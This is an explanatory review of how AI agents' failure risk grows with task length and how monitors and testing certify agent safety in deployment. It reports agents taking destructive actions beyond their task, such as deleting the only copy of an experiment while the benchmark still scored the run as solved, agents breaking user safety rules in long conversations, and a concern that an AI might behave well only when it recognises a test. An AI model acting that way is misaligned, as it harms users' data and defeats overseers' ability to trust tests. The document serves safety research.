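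In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord suggested a simple explanation for why success rates decline with task length. If a task is a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt, and the risk of failure per unit of task length is constant, the probability of success falls exponentially with length. The 50% horizon h is then a half-life, measured in human working time, and the agent completes a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/h).

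High reliability then requires much shorter tasks. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of about five hours and a 99% horizon of only 14 minutes. The union bound gives almost the same 99% horizon, since the hazard is about 0.07% per minute of human time and adds up to 1% in just under 14 minutes. The 50% horizon would have to double about six times for the 99% horizon to reach 16 hours, which would take three to three and a half years at the two growth rates above.

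### Whether the hazard is constant

Later analyses moved away from a constant hazard. Zhao (2026) recounts in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that Hamilton fitted curves of the form exp(−(t/s)^κ) to such data, where s sets the time scale and κ the shape. The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and falls during the task if κ is below 1. Hamilton found κ values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, and in 2026 Ord concluded that the hazard probably declines as a task goes on.

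A hazard rate that falls as a task goes on would improve an agent's chances on very long tasks but make high reliability harder to reach. The table compares two models that both have a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

| Required success rate | Longest task, constant hazard | Longest task, κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53 hours | 118 hours |
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours |
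| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |

Zhao shows that a horizon curve isn't enough to determine how the hazard changes within a task. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant hazard of 10% per hour and the other half a constant 1%. The average hazard starts at 5.5%. After 50 hours, nearly all the surviving attempts are on the easier tasks, and the average is 1.1%. The fitted curve therefore has a falling hazard, although the hazard is constant within each task. Even a hazard that rises within every task can produce such a curve if the tasks differ enough in difficulty.

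If the hazard is constant within each task, succeeding four times in a row on a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once on an equally difficult four-hour task. The horizon for four successes in a row should then be a quarter of the horizon for one success. Merlet Echavarría and colleagues, whose work Zhao cites, found in METR's data that the four-success horizon was shorter by a factor of only about 2.3 to 2.4. In Zhao's model, this means that the hazard rises during a task, so a single run can be as risky as four separate runs without being four times as long.

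This calculation assumes that the first hour of a four-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption in four preregistered experiments with two open reasoning models. Doubling the number of steps requested lowered average accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Much of the effect came from the longer lists in the prompt. The hazard in METR's data may therefore appear to rise partly because long tasks are harder from the start.

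*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports more direct evidence of a rising hazard. Mean accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. But these averages include steps taken after an earlier error, whereas the hazard covers only runs that have not yet failed. Accuracy would also fall if the hazard were constant and agents seldom recovered from mistakes.

The evidence doesn't settle whether the hazard rises or falls, but it suggests that an estimate of the per-step failure probability ε from short runs may be too low even for the first steps of a long run. Testers therefore need to estimate ε from runs of the intended length.

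### A million steps without an error

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* argues that every model must eventually fall below any fixed reliability target, because no model is perfectly accurate at each step. This is true if the effort per step stays the same however long the run is. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) instead increase the number of model calls per step as the run gets longer.

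The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. Earlier language models that had to write out the whole solution usually managed five or six disks, but their success rate dropped to zero as more were added.

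Meyerson and colleagues used each model call to work out a single move. The prompt contained a correct general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. For each move, the system sampled answers until one had k more votes than any other.

To see how well this works, suppose there are only two possible answers and each call independently gives the right one with probability p. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead. Swapping every vote produces a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The first sequence contains k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1−p))^k times as probable as the second. This ratio is the same for every such pair of sequences, so it is also the ratio between the total chances of a right and a wrong result. Hence

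Pr(wrong answer wins) = 1/(1 + (p/(1−p))^k).

By the union bound, the chance of any wrong move in T steps is at most T times this. It stays within a budget δ if k is at least about

ln(T/δ)/ln(p/(1−p)).

The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of T. With 99% accuracy per call, each additional vote of lead makes a wrong result about 99 times less likely. Without voting, the union bound for a million steps is 10,000. A lead of four votes reduces it to 1.04%, slightly over a 1% budget, and a lead of five reduces it to about 0.01%. A hundred million steps require a lead of six. With a lead of five, the system makes about 5.1 calls per step on average.

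The actual run used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that makes an error on roughly one move in a thousand. At that rate, the expected number of errors in the whole run would be about one with a lead of two votes and about 0.001 with a lead of three. Meyerson and colleagues chose a lead of three, and the system completed all the moves without an error.

Independence between votes mattered more than average accuracy. If errors had been independent and equally likely at every step, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million steps. Both were wrong far more often when the system accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, apparently because the model repeatedly made mistakes at some positions. Meyerson and colleagues therefore discarded every answer longer than 750 tokens (short pieces of text) or in the wrong format, and asked the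 model again. This removed many of the shared errors, although one step still took 18 rounds of voting.

### Where voting stops working

The formula requires the right answer to be the most likely one at every step, which is a much stronger condition than high average accuracy. A model that is always right on 99% of steps and always wrong on the rest has 99% average accuracy, but voting doesn't help it at all, and a single bad step is enough to make a run fail. If the right answer has a probability of only 40% at one step, the wrong answer wins the vote there 88% of the time with k = 5, and more often with a larger k.

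The puzzle also differs from open-ended work in that the strategy is known in advance, a short prompt can describe the whole situation, and correct answers match exactly, so the system can count them. By contrast, two programmers who fix the same fault may write quite different code, and both versions may be right. Longer steps make agreement even rarer. If each call had to produce 1,000 consecutive moves with 99% accuracy per move, then by Meyerson and colleagues' formula the cost would be about 23,000 times that of single moves.

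*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that doesn't need identical answers. The system generates several candidate actions, and a model compares them in pairs and picks the best. On SWE-bench Verified, a test set of real software faults, a single attempt by GPT-5.4 nano solved 67.0% of tasks. With eight attempts per task, at least one was correct on 79.0% of tasks, which is the most that selecting among them could achieve. The method selected a correct attempt on 76.4%.

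Their guarantee for a whole run doesn't assume independent steps. Let εₜ be the chance of a failure at step t given everything that has happened so far, so it may differ from run to run. Then

Pr(any failure in T steps) ≤ E[ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T],

where the expectation covers the states that the agent actually reaches. As in the tighter version of Nayebi's bound, the proof adds up the chances of a first failure at each step, and the chance at step t is at most the expected value of εₜ. The running total in the guardrail example relies on the same principle.

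The expected sum of the per-step risks can give a much better bound than applying the worst step's risk to every step. Suppose a run of 1,000 steps normally contains ten difficult steps, each with a 1% risk of failure, and the rest each have a risk of 0.01%. Using the worst risk for every step gives a bound of 10, while the expected sum is about 0.2. However, the lemma requires a valid εₜ in every state the agent can reach, including those it reaches by mistake.

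Repeated comparisons can make εₜ small even if the judge is only slightly better than chance. The number of comparisons needed again grows with the logarithm of T, but it starts high when the judge is weak. In one test with access to the surrounding code, the judge preferred the better candidate 59% of the time. If that rate held for every pair, a run of 1,000 steps with eight candidates per step and a 1% failure budget would take about 1,000 votes per pair, with half the budget reserved for steps without a useful candidate. But 59% is an average, and if the judge reliably prefers the wrong candidate in a particular pair, repeating the comparison won't correct the error.

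### Getting lost and recovering

So far every error has counted as a failure, but an agent may notice a mistake and repair it. Wang and colleagues model this with three states. The agent starts clean, and at each step it makes an error with probability q and becomes contaminated, meaning that it carries on with a false belief or a damaged file. At each step, a contaminated agent recovers with probability r and fails irreversibly with probability b.

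With q = 0.03, b = 0.05 and no recovery, the agent has an 11% chance of getting through 100 steps without an irreversible failure. If r is 0.25, this rises to 64%. The numbers are illustrative, not measured, but they show how much recovery can matter when the error rate stays the same. Each contamination now ends in failure with probability b/(r+b), or one in six, so the union bound for a run of T steps is

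T × 0.03 × 1/6 = 0.005T.

At 100 steps this gives 0.5, compared with 3 if every error counts as a failure. The factor of one sixth has the same role as μ in the guarantee for DAgger. Recovery slows the growth but doesn't stop it, and the agent has only a 1% chance of completing 1,000 steps without failing.

The model also produces a rising hazard without any fatigue or lengthening prompts. A clean agent has to become contaminated before it can fail, so the hazard starts at zero. With r = 0.25, it levels off at about 0.46% per step.

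Real agents often fail to recover from mistakes. Rahman and colleagues analysed 2,518 runs of agents that repaired software, worked in a computer terminal or analysed biological data. Annotators marked the first mistake in each run. After that mistake, the agent still solved the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never noticed that anything was wrong. When there was no error message or other visible sign of trouble, it caught its mistake in only about one run in seven.

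Feedback from the environment made a large difference. Agents in the software tasks overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still solved 72% of the tasks, because failing tests showed them what to fix. Agents in the terminal tasks usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks. If we apply the three-state model to these results, r depends on the environment as much as on the agent. Designers may be able to make safe runs longer by adding checks that return clear errors, even if the agent doesn't improve.

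*When to Intervene?* (2026) reports higher recovery rates than Rahman and colleagues' 30.5%. On desktop tasks, agents recovered from 659 of 1,202 errors (54.8%) without help. On web tasks the rate was 32.8%, and the median recovery took two steps. The difference between the studies may be partly because *When to Intervene?* counts errors, while Rahman and colleagues count whole runs. If a run contains two errors and the agent repairs each independently with a probability of 54.8%, it repairs both only 30% of the time.

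Recovery can also fail after an agent or a tool has noticed the problem. In 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, 72% contained evidence against the agent's mistake before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response completely removed the false belief or damaged data behind it. A typical response changed the next action but left the belief that had caused the problem in place. These figures overstate the difficulty of recovery because the sample excludes runs in which the agent recovered and succeeded. Another limitation is that a language model annotated the runs.

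### Correcting for dependent steps

Rahman and colleagues also measured how errors cluster. In terminal tasks, a step was wrong 5.3% of the time after a correct step and 58.1% of the time after a wrong one. For software repair, the figures were 3.0% and 40.4%. Part of this contrast may come from difficult tasks, where errors are common throughout. But errors also seem to cause further errors. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sinha and colleagues in which inserting false earlier outputs into a model's record lowered its later accuracy.

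If every terminal run followed the two average rates, a run of 33 steps, the average length, would contain 3.6 wrong steps on average. That number is the union bound on the chance of at least one wrong step, while the exact chance is 83%. Hunter's inequality, which counts each unbroken series of wrong steps once, gives a bound of 1.6. The union bound is about four times too high because wrong steps cluster, but even the exact figure leaves only a 17% chance of an error-free run.

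Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, try to correct the product formula for such dependence. Let p be the overall success rate at a given step and R the chance that the run has been free of failures before it. If ρ is the correlation between success at this step and a clean run so far, then the success rate after a clean run differs from p by

ρ √(p(1−p)) √((1−R)/R).

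The sum of the absolute values of these differences over all steps bounds the error of the product formula. As the run gets longer, R falls and the last factor grows. With 90% success per step, a correlation of about 0.13 pushes the total correction above 1 at 20 steps, which makes it vacuous. More reliable steps don't solve the problem, since with 99.9% success per step and a run of 1,000 steps, a correlation of only 0.04 makes the correction vacuous.

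Knowing the sign of the correlation is more useful than knowing the size of the correction, because the sign shows whether multiplying the steps' overall success rates gives a safe estimate. If success at every step is more likely after a clean run, the product can only underestimate the reliability of the whole run, so it is safe to use. Lin and colleagues found this pattern for two models in ALFWorld, a text-based game about household tasks. In question-answering chains, only one of four conditions showed a positive correlation, and it was weak. An agent with a hidden defect that will eventually cause a failure has the opposite pattern, so the product overestimates its reliability.

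Using the true hazard at each step would avoid the correction, but estimating that hazard requires runs that have survived to that step. With a hazard of 1% per step, only about 66 of 10,000 runs get past 500 steps without a failure. When safety failures are rare, many runs survive, but there are few or no failures from which to estimate the hazard.

### Success on average and success every time

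An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails occasionally on every task or always on the same ones. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a test on retail customer service in which GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts and in all eight of eight attempts on 25% of the tasks. If every task had the same 61% chance and the attempts were independent, the second figure would be only 2%. The agent was much more consistent on some tasks than on others, and an operator who knew which tasks those were could rely on it for far longer than the average suggests.

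The effect of task length also varies with the kind of work. Khanal and colleagues tested ten open models on 396 tasks in 23,392 runs. The shortest tasks take a person at most five minutes and the longest at least two hours. From the shortest tasks to the longest, the average share of the work completed fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. No single hazard rate per minute of human time fits both kinds of work. One reason may be that a task that takes a person hours doesn't necessarily require many more actions from an agent. Giving the agents a separate memory did not help any of the ten models on the longer tasks.

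The models that did best on medium-length tasks were often not the most reliable on the longest ones. The more capable models also broke down into disorganised tool use more often, in up to 19% of runs. Khanal and colleagues attribute this to the models' more ambitious strategies. A model chosen for its accuracy on short tasks can therefore be a poor choice for long ones.

None of these success rates measures safety. In one run that Rahman and colleagues studied, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. It then finished its task, and the benchmark scored the run as solved. Their audit found 65 unsafe actions in all, none of which was necessary for the task and 75% of which were irreversible.

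The runs contained about 78,000 steps, so the rate was roughly one unsafe action per 1,200 steps. At that rate, the union bound reaches 1 after 1,200 steps, and a 1% failure budget covers only 12 steps. The estimate is rough because the two automated judges in the audit often disagreed about which actions were unsafe. Many of the unsafe actions came late in long runs, when the agent was short of space, so the rate could be higher in longer runs.

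Some ways of improving task success increase this exposure. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model to pick the best of several attempts. With five attempts per task, this raised success on the terminal tasks from 81.8% to 90.2%. In a sandbox, the four rejected attempts do no harm. If all five act on real files or accounts, the expected number of unsafe actions is five times as high as for a single attempt, and discarding an attempt doesn't restore any files it deleted.

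## Certificates for agents in deployment

Success rates and audits describe runs that have already ended. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 assign a probability of safe operation to an agent while it is still running. They combine risks in different ways, but each needs reliable figures for the risk of a step, a layer or a state, which are much harder to obtain than one would expect from the formulas.

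### Adding up the risks of single steps

Zhong and Zhu separate what they can prove from what they can only estimate. They first define an envelope, which lists the actions the language model may propose, what the checking program can observe, how it can intervene, and which disturbances may follow. They then compute the safe states, from which the checking program can keep the agent safe whatever happens inside the envelope. The agent can leave these states only if something falls outside the envelope, such as a proposal that nobody listed. If the chance of this at step t is at most εₜ, whatever happened in earlier steps, the agent leaves the safe states within T steps with probability at most ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T.

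The design was tested on a simulated service with two servers, only one of which was valid at any moment. Models from three families produced 450 sequences of proposals for tasks with two, four or six updates. In 428 sequences, every proposal stayed inside the envelope, and the checking program completed the task each time without a violation. This confirms that, in a controlled setting, the program works as the proof predicts, but it doesn't show how often real tools would leave the envelope. A weakened version that had no information about which server was valid also had no violations, but it completed no tasks because its only safe move was to wait.

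The other 22 sequences (4.9%) left the envelope. In the test this only ended the episode, but the bound counts it as a possible loss of safety, and at that rate the sum exceeds 1 after about 20 tasks. Task length made little difference: 7 of 150 sequences left the envelope with two updates, 7 of 150 with four, and 8 of 150 with six. If the risk per proposal were constant, the longest tasks would have failed about three times as often as the shortest. The numbers are small, but they fit a model that either misunderstands a task or doesn't. If so, adding up the risks per proposal overstates the total.

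Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, start from a failure budget δ and work backwards. They attribute the risk of a deployed AI system to its datasets, its hardware and its models, and set a maximum risk level for each of these three components. A monitor estimates the probability that each component will exceed its limit at each of the next T steps, and restricts the system if an estimate is too high. With an equal split, every estimate must be at most

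δ/(3T) − ε_cal,

where ε_cal is the most by which an estimate can be too low. By the same use of Boole's inequality as in the robot planner, all three components then stay within their limits for all T steps with probability at least 1−δ.

For δ = 1% and T = 1,000, each component's share at each step is 3.3 in a million. The calibration error must also be smaller than this, or no estimate will be low enough. A monitor whose probabilities may be one percentage point too low can't certify even a single step. Banerjee and Raju say that developers must calibrate the estimates and show that the limits are achievable for each system.

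The split is probably much stricter than necessary. In the model, component risks change slowly, so a dataset whose risk exceeds its limit at one step will usually still exceed it at the next. The sum counts this one problem at every step, just as the robot planner counts one collision many times. Shorter time steps make the requirement stricter even though the system is no more dangerous.

Staying within the limits also doesn't rule out harm, because Banerjee and Raju define risk as expected harm. Suppose harm either happens or doesn't at each step, and the limits together allow a probability b of harm per step. The chance of any harm in T steps is at most Tb + δ, the same form as for the Bayesian guardrail.

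Banerjee and Raju prove a different kind of bound for endless runs. If any excess over the limits tends to shrink from step to step, apart from a small constant disturbance, then the probability of a large excess at any one late step stays below a fixed value. That value doesn't grow with time because it applies to each step separately, so an agent could satisfy the bound and still exceed its limits repeatedly. The bound concerns the monitor's risk ratings, which may differ from the true risks.

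### Multiplying across layers

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, divide the safety check by when the necessary information becomes available. Their example is a robot in a care home. Before it moves, a first layer checks its plan against the caregiver's instructions and the home's rules. A second layer uses sensor data to decide whether the robot may operate in the present conditions, for example in a dimly lit corridor. A third layer controls speed and force during the movement itself. Each layer guarantees something on the assumption that the layer before it has done its job, so the chain rule of probability applies:

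Pr(safe) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃,

where p₂ is the chance that the second layer's guarantee holds given that the first one does, and p₃ is the chance for the third given the first two. This is exact and doesn't require independence.

With illustrative values of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96, the product is 0.857. A union bound that uses the layers' overall success rates of 95%, 90% and 92% gives only 0.77. If the layers were independent, multiplying those same rates would give 0.787, so little of the difference comes from multiplying instead of adding. The remaining seven percentage points come from the assumption that a plan which passes the first check is easier for the later layers to handle. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on the deployment.

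One of their other formulas is wrong. It starts from the union bound's 0.77, adds the probability that both layers fail for each of the three pairs of layers, and gives 0.83 as a lower bound on safety. Their exact formula gives 0.826 for the same inputs, which is below that bound. A run in which all three layers fail belongs to all three pairs, so the formula adds its probability back three times when it should do so twice. Hunter's inequality, which uses only two of the pairs, gives a valid bound of 0.81.

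The product covers one plan. If the robot carries out ten independent plans, each with a 0.857 chance of being safe, the chance that all ten are safe is only 21%. The three factors must also be estimated from recorded runs in which each step depends on earlier ones, and several layers may use the same language model. Bensalem and colleagues describe estimating the factors as an open problem.

### Predicting failure from recorded behaviour

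A monitor can also use the agent's past behaviour to learn how risks combine. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes each moment by the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the household robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. Counting how often one state follows another gives a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of the next state depends only on the present one. In the paper's example, the robot turned on the stove in 31 of 184 recorded steps from the state where the stove was off, which gives that transition a probability of 17%.

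While the agent runs, ProbGuard uses the chain to calculate the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state, and intervenes when this falls below a threshold. It therefore doesn't need a union bound over steps. However, the accuracy of the prediction depends on the questions that define the state. If the danger depends on how long the stove has been on, the state must include that duration. For rules with a deadline, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues add a countdown to the state.

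The ProbGuard tests used seven simulated driving scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation, with driving software that was not a language model. ProbGuard gave a warning before every violation. At the strictest of three thresholds, average warning times ranged from 0.77 to 38.66 seconds. At the loosest, one average was a hundredth of a second, too late to brake. With a threshold that caused no false alarms, warnings came up to 15.84 seconds ahead.

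In household tasks, adding a warning to the language model's prompt reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent still completed 80% as many tasks as before. Stopping the agent instead reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than with warnings. If these reductions applied equally to every step, the same failure budget would cover about three times as many steps with warnings and sixteen times as many with stopping.

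These results are useful for a monitor, but they don't certify its probabilities. ProbGuard's theorem gives the number of visits to each state needed for accurate predictions. Small errors in the transition probabilities can add up over a long future, and in driving the factor that measures this effect is between 10 million and 100 million. The required number of visits grows with the square of that factor, so an accuracy of one percentage point would take more than 10¹⁶ visits to each state. For driving, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues therefore use a narrower guarantee that covers only the property they monitor. They learned each model from 30 recorded runs, which they say is well below what certification requires.

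Unrecorded events are especially hard to handle. If the model uses plain frequencies, as in the driving tests, an accident absent from the 30 runs gets probability zero. ProbGuard's standard method instead adds one imaginary observation to every possible transition. Suppose a state has 97 recorded visits and three possible successors, one of which is unsafe and has never been observed. The unsafe successor gets a probability of 1/100, and if the agent returns to that state 100 times, the predicted probability of failure is about 63%. As the run continues indefinitely, this probability approaches 100%, unless the agent can reach a state from which it can no longer fail. The calculation is therefore most useful for tasks that end.

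### When a violation becomes certain

The same thing happens in reality if the hazard has a positive floor. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, consider an agent with a safety rule and count the occasions on which it could break that rule. Suppose that after every history without a violation, the chance of breaking the rule on the next occasion is at least ε. Each occasion then multiplies the chance of a clean record by at most 1−ε, so

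Pr(at least one violation in n occasions) ≥ 1−(1−ε)^n.

Here the same expression is a lower bound on the failure probability, whereas it was an upper bound for agents whose hazard is at most ε. It tends to 1 as the run gets longer, without any assumption of independence. A better proof can't remove this growth, because the agent does become almost certain to fail.

A violation can be certain eventually even if the hazard shrinks towards zero. With hazards of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of a clean record after n occasions is 1/(n+1), which tends to zero. With hazards of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the chance never falls below about 29%. The chance tends to zero unless the hazards have a finite sum, as with the budget for an endless run.

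Here n is the number of safety-critical opportunities, not the number of dialogue turns. In one test case, a user asks the agent to delete a file but to make a backup first. After 84 messages about harmless topics, the user asks the agent to resume the task. The conversation contains only one deletion, so n is 1. But its length can still affect ε, because the agent may overlook a rule it last saw many messages ago.

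Shen and colleagues tested this with 103 scenarios involving files, email, money and other everyday tasks. Each scenario had versions with a short and a long history, and the final request either repeated the safety rule or didn't. They ran every version five times with each of seven models. GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule in 1.0% of runs when the history was short or the request repeated the rule, and in 12.4% when the history was long and the request didn't repeat it. An estimate of ε from short conversations would have been about twelve times too low for long ones without a reminder.

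The main measure is how often a model acted safely with the reminder but broke the rule without it. This rate was 11.5% for GPT-5.5 and ranged from 6.8% for Kimi-K2.6 to 27.8% for the small model Qwen3.5-4B. Nobody had attacked the agents or tried to mislead them.

If GPT-5.5 had an independent 12.4% chance of breaking the rule on each occasion, it would have a 73% chance of breaking it at least once in ten occasions. But the experiment measured an average over scenarios, whereas the theorem requires a minimum hazard that applies after every safe history. The model might be very reliable with some rules and often forget others. The results show that the hazard can be high in long conversations, but they don't establish a minimum.

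The STAR-Guard defence stores safety rules when the user states them, repeats the relevant ones when a task resumes, and checks each proposed action with fixed code before it takes effect. With it, GPT-5.5 broke no rules in 515 long conversations without a reminder, and its rate of safe completion rose from 76.3% to 94.0%. For Qwen-3.6, unsafe completions fell from 9.5% to 1.2%. Shen and colleagues note that some risk remains if an earlier part of the system fails, for example by not recognising a rule. Observing no violations in 515 runs also doesn't establish that the hazard is zero.

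### How many clean trials are enough

If n independent trials produce no failures, the lowest upper bound they support on the failure probability is about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This is known as the rule of three. If the true failure probability is p, all n trials succeed with probability (1−p)^n, which is below 5% once p is larger than about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

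For STAR-Guard's 515 clean runs, this gives a bound of 0.58% per occasion, so a 5% failure budget covers eight occasions. But the runs were not fully independent, because they were 103 scenarios repeated five times. If we count each scenario once, the bound is 2.9% and the budget covers one occasion.

CENTRY's equal split requires far more testing. Showing that a component exceeds its limit with probability at most 3.3 in a million takes about 900,000 independent trials without a failure. A component whose true probability is exactly 3.3 in a million would pass this test only 5% of the time, and a 90% chance of passing requires a probability nearly thirty times lower. Keeping the total chance of a misleading result at 5% across all three components' tests raises the number of trials to about 1.2 million each.

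A developer is unlikely to obtain so many independent trials by watching one agent, because even a thousand consecutive steps are not independent if an early misunderstanding affects all of them.

### Testing whole runs

Testers can avoid the per-step figures by treating each complete run as one trial. About 300 independent runs without a failure support an upper bound of 1% on the probability that a run fails. Vincent and colleagues use this method to bound a robot's failure probability from simulated runs. The steps within a run can depend on each other in any way, because only the runs have to be independent.

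The table compares the two approaches for a failure budget of 1%.

| Steps per run | Permitted risk per component and step | Clean trials per component | Clean whole runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 in 10,000 | 9,000 | 300 |
| 100 | 3.3 in 100,000 | 90,000 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 in a million | 900,000 | 300 |
| 10,000 | 3.3 in 10 million | 9 million | 300 |

The last column understates how much testing whole runs require, because longer runs take longer to test. Three hundred runs of 1,000 steps contain 300,000 steps, and the step-by-step approach would also need 300,000 clean trials if there were one component instead of three. The advantage of testing whole runs is that it needs no assumption about how the steps depend on each other. When an agent's failures cluster within a few runs, whole-run testing can therefore give a useful certificate where the step-by-step approach gives none.

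A 1% bound on the probability of failure is modest. An agent that causes serious harm in one run out of a thousand has a 74% chance of completing a 300-run test without a failure. If one failure occurs during the test, the testers need about 470 runs in total to establish the same bound. The certificate also covers only one future run, so over 20 runs the union bound on the probability of at least one failure is 20%.

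If the runs come from a simulator, the bound also depends on the horizon because the simulator's model error accumulates over the steps. For the warehouse robot, this error adds 9.5 percentage points over 1,000 steps, so 300 simulated runs without a failure bound the real-world failure probability at 10.5% rather than 1%.

### Changes in use and missing failure modes

A test of whole runs applies only to runs like those in the test. If the total variation distance between the tested runs and the real ones is v, the real failure probability can be higher than the tested one by up to v. For example, if 5% of users' requests are of a kind the testers didn't include, the 1% bound becomes about 6%, because the agent might fail at every one of those requests. Bengio is concerned that an AI system might recognise a test and behave well during it. In that extreme case, the tested and real runs could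 differ completely.

Conditions also change after the test. Bensalem and colleagues distinguish changes in the environment from new kinds of plans that the language model produces by chance. They say that if a provider replaces the model, engineers have to estimate every layer's probabilities again from new runs. They propose guarantees that weaken gradually as conditions move away from those of the test. This requires a measure of how far apart two situations are. Such measures exist for speeds and distances, but not yet for the meaning of plans written in ordinary language.

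The sums leave out any failure mode that the designers didn't think of. ProbGuard's monitor can predict only the dangers that its yes-or-no questions describe. Banerjee and Raju leave out human oversight, outside tools and interactions between AI systems, and suggest adding components for them. Adding a fourth component for a known risk would lower each share of the budget only from δ/(3T) to δ/(4T), but somebody would have to estimate that risk. Bensalem and colleagues' layers don't check messages from other agents, which could mislead the agent without containing any forbidden instruction.

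Testing whole runs has an advantage here because testers can observe failures that nobody predicted, though they still have to recognise them as failures. The agent that deleted the only copy of an experiment passed its benchmark because its score depended only on the finished task.

### Renewing the certificate

One response to these changes is to certify the agent for a short period and then test it again. Retesting can reveal that the model or its environment has changed, but it doesn't reset the risk already accumulated. If an agent has a 1% failure bound for each month, the union bound for a year is 12%.

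Keeping the yearly total at 1% allows 0.083% per month. Each monthly certificate then requires about 3,600 clean month-long runs, which take as much testing time as the 300 year-long runs that would support a single yearly certificate. Twelve monthly renewals therefore take twelve times as much testing, but they rely on more recent evidence.

The chances of a misleading test add up too. An agent whose true risk is above the limit can still pass each test with probability up to 5%. Keeping the total chance of a misleading result to 5% over twelve tests takes about 6,600 runs per month instead of 3,600. For continual testing, Bensalem and colleagues suggest anytime-valid methods, whose confidence bounds hold however often someone checks the results. Like the Bayesian guardrail, these methods rely on supermartingales instead of a union bound over time. Their bounds are wider, and old data can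 still mislead if the agent has changed.

Each test must also start from the conditions the agent will be in. An agent in its sixth month may have a long history of old instructions, while a fresh copy in a test has none. Shen and colleagues' results suggest that this difference can matter a great deal. Operators could clear the history at the start of each period, which would make the periods more alike and might prevent the hazard from rising, but they would then have to restate every safety rule in it that still applies.
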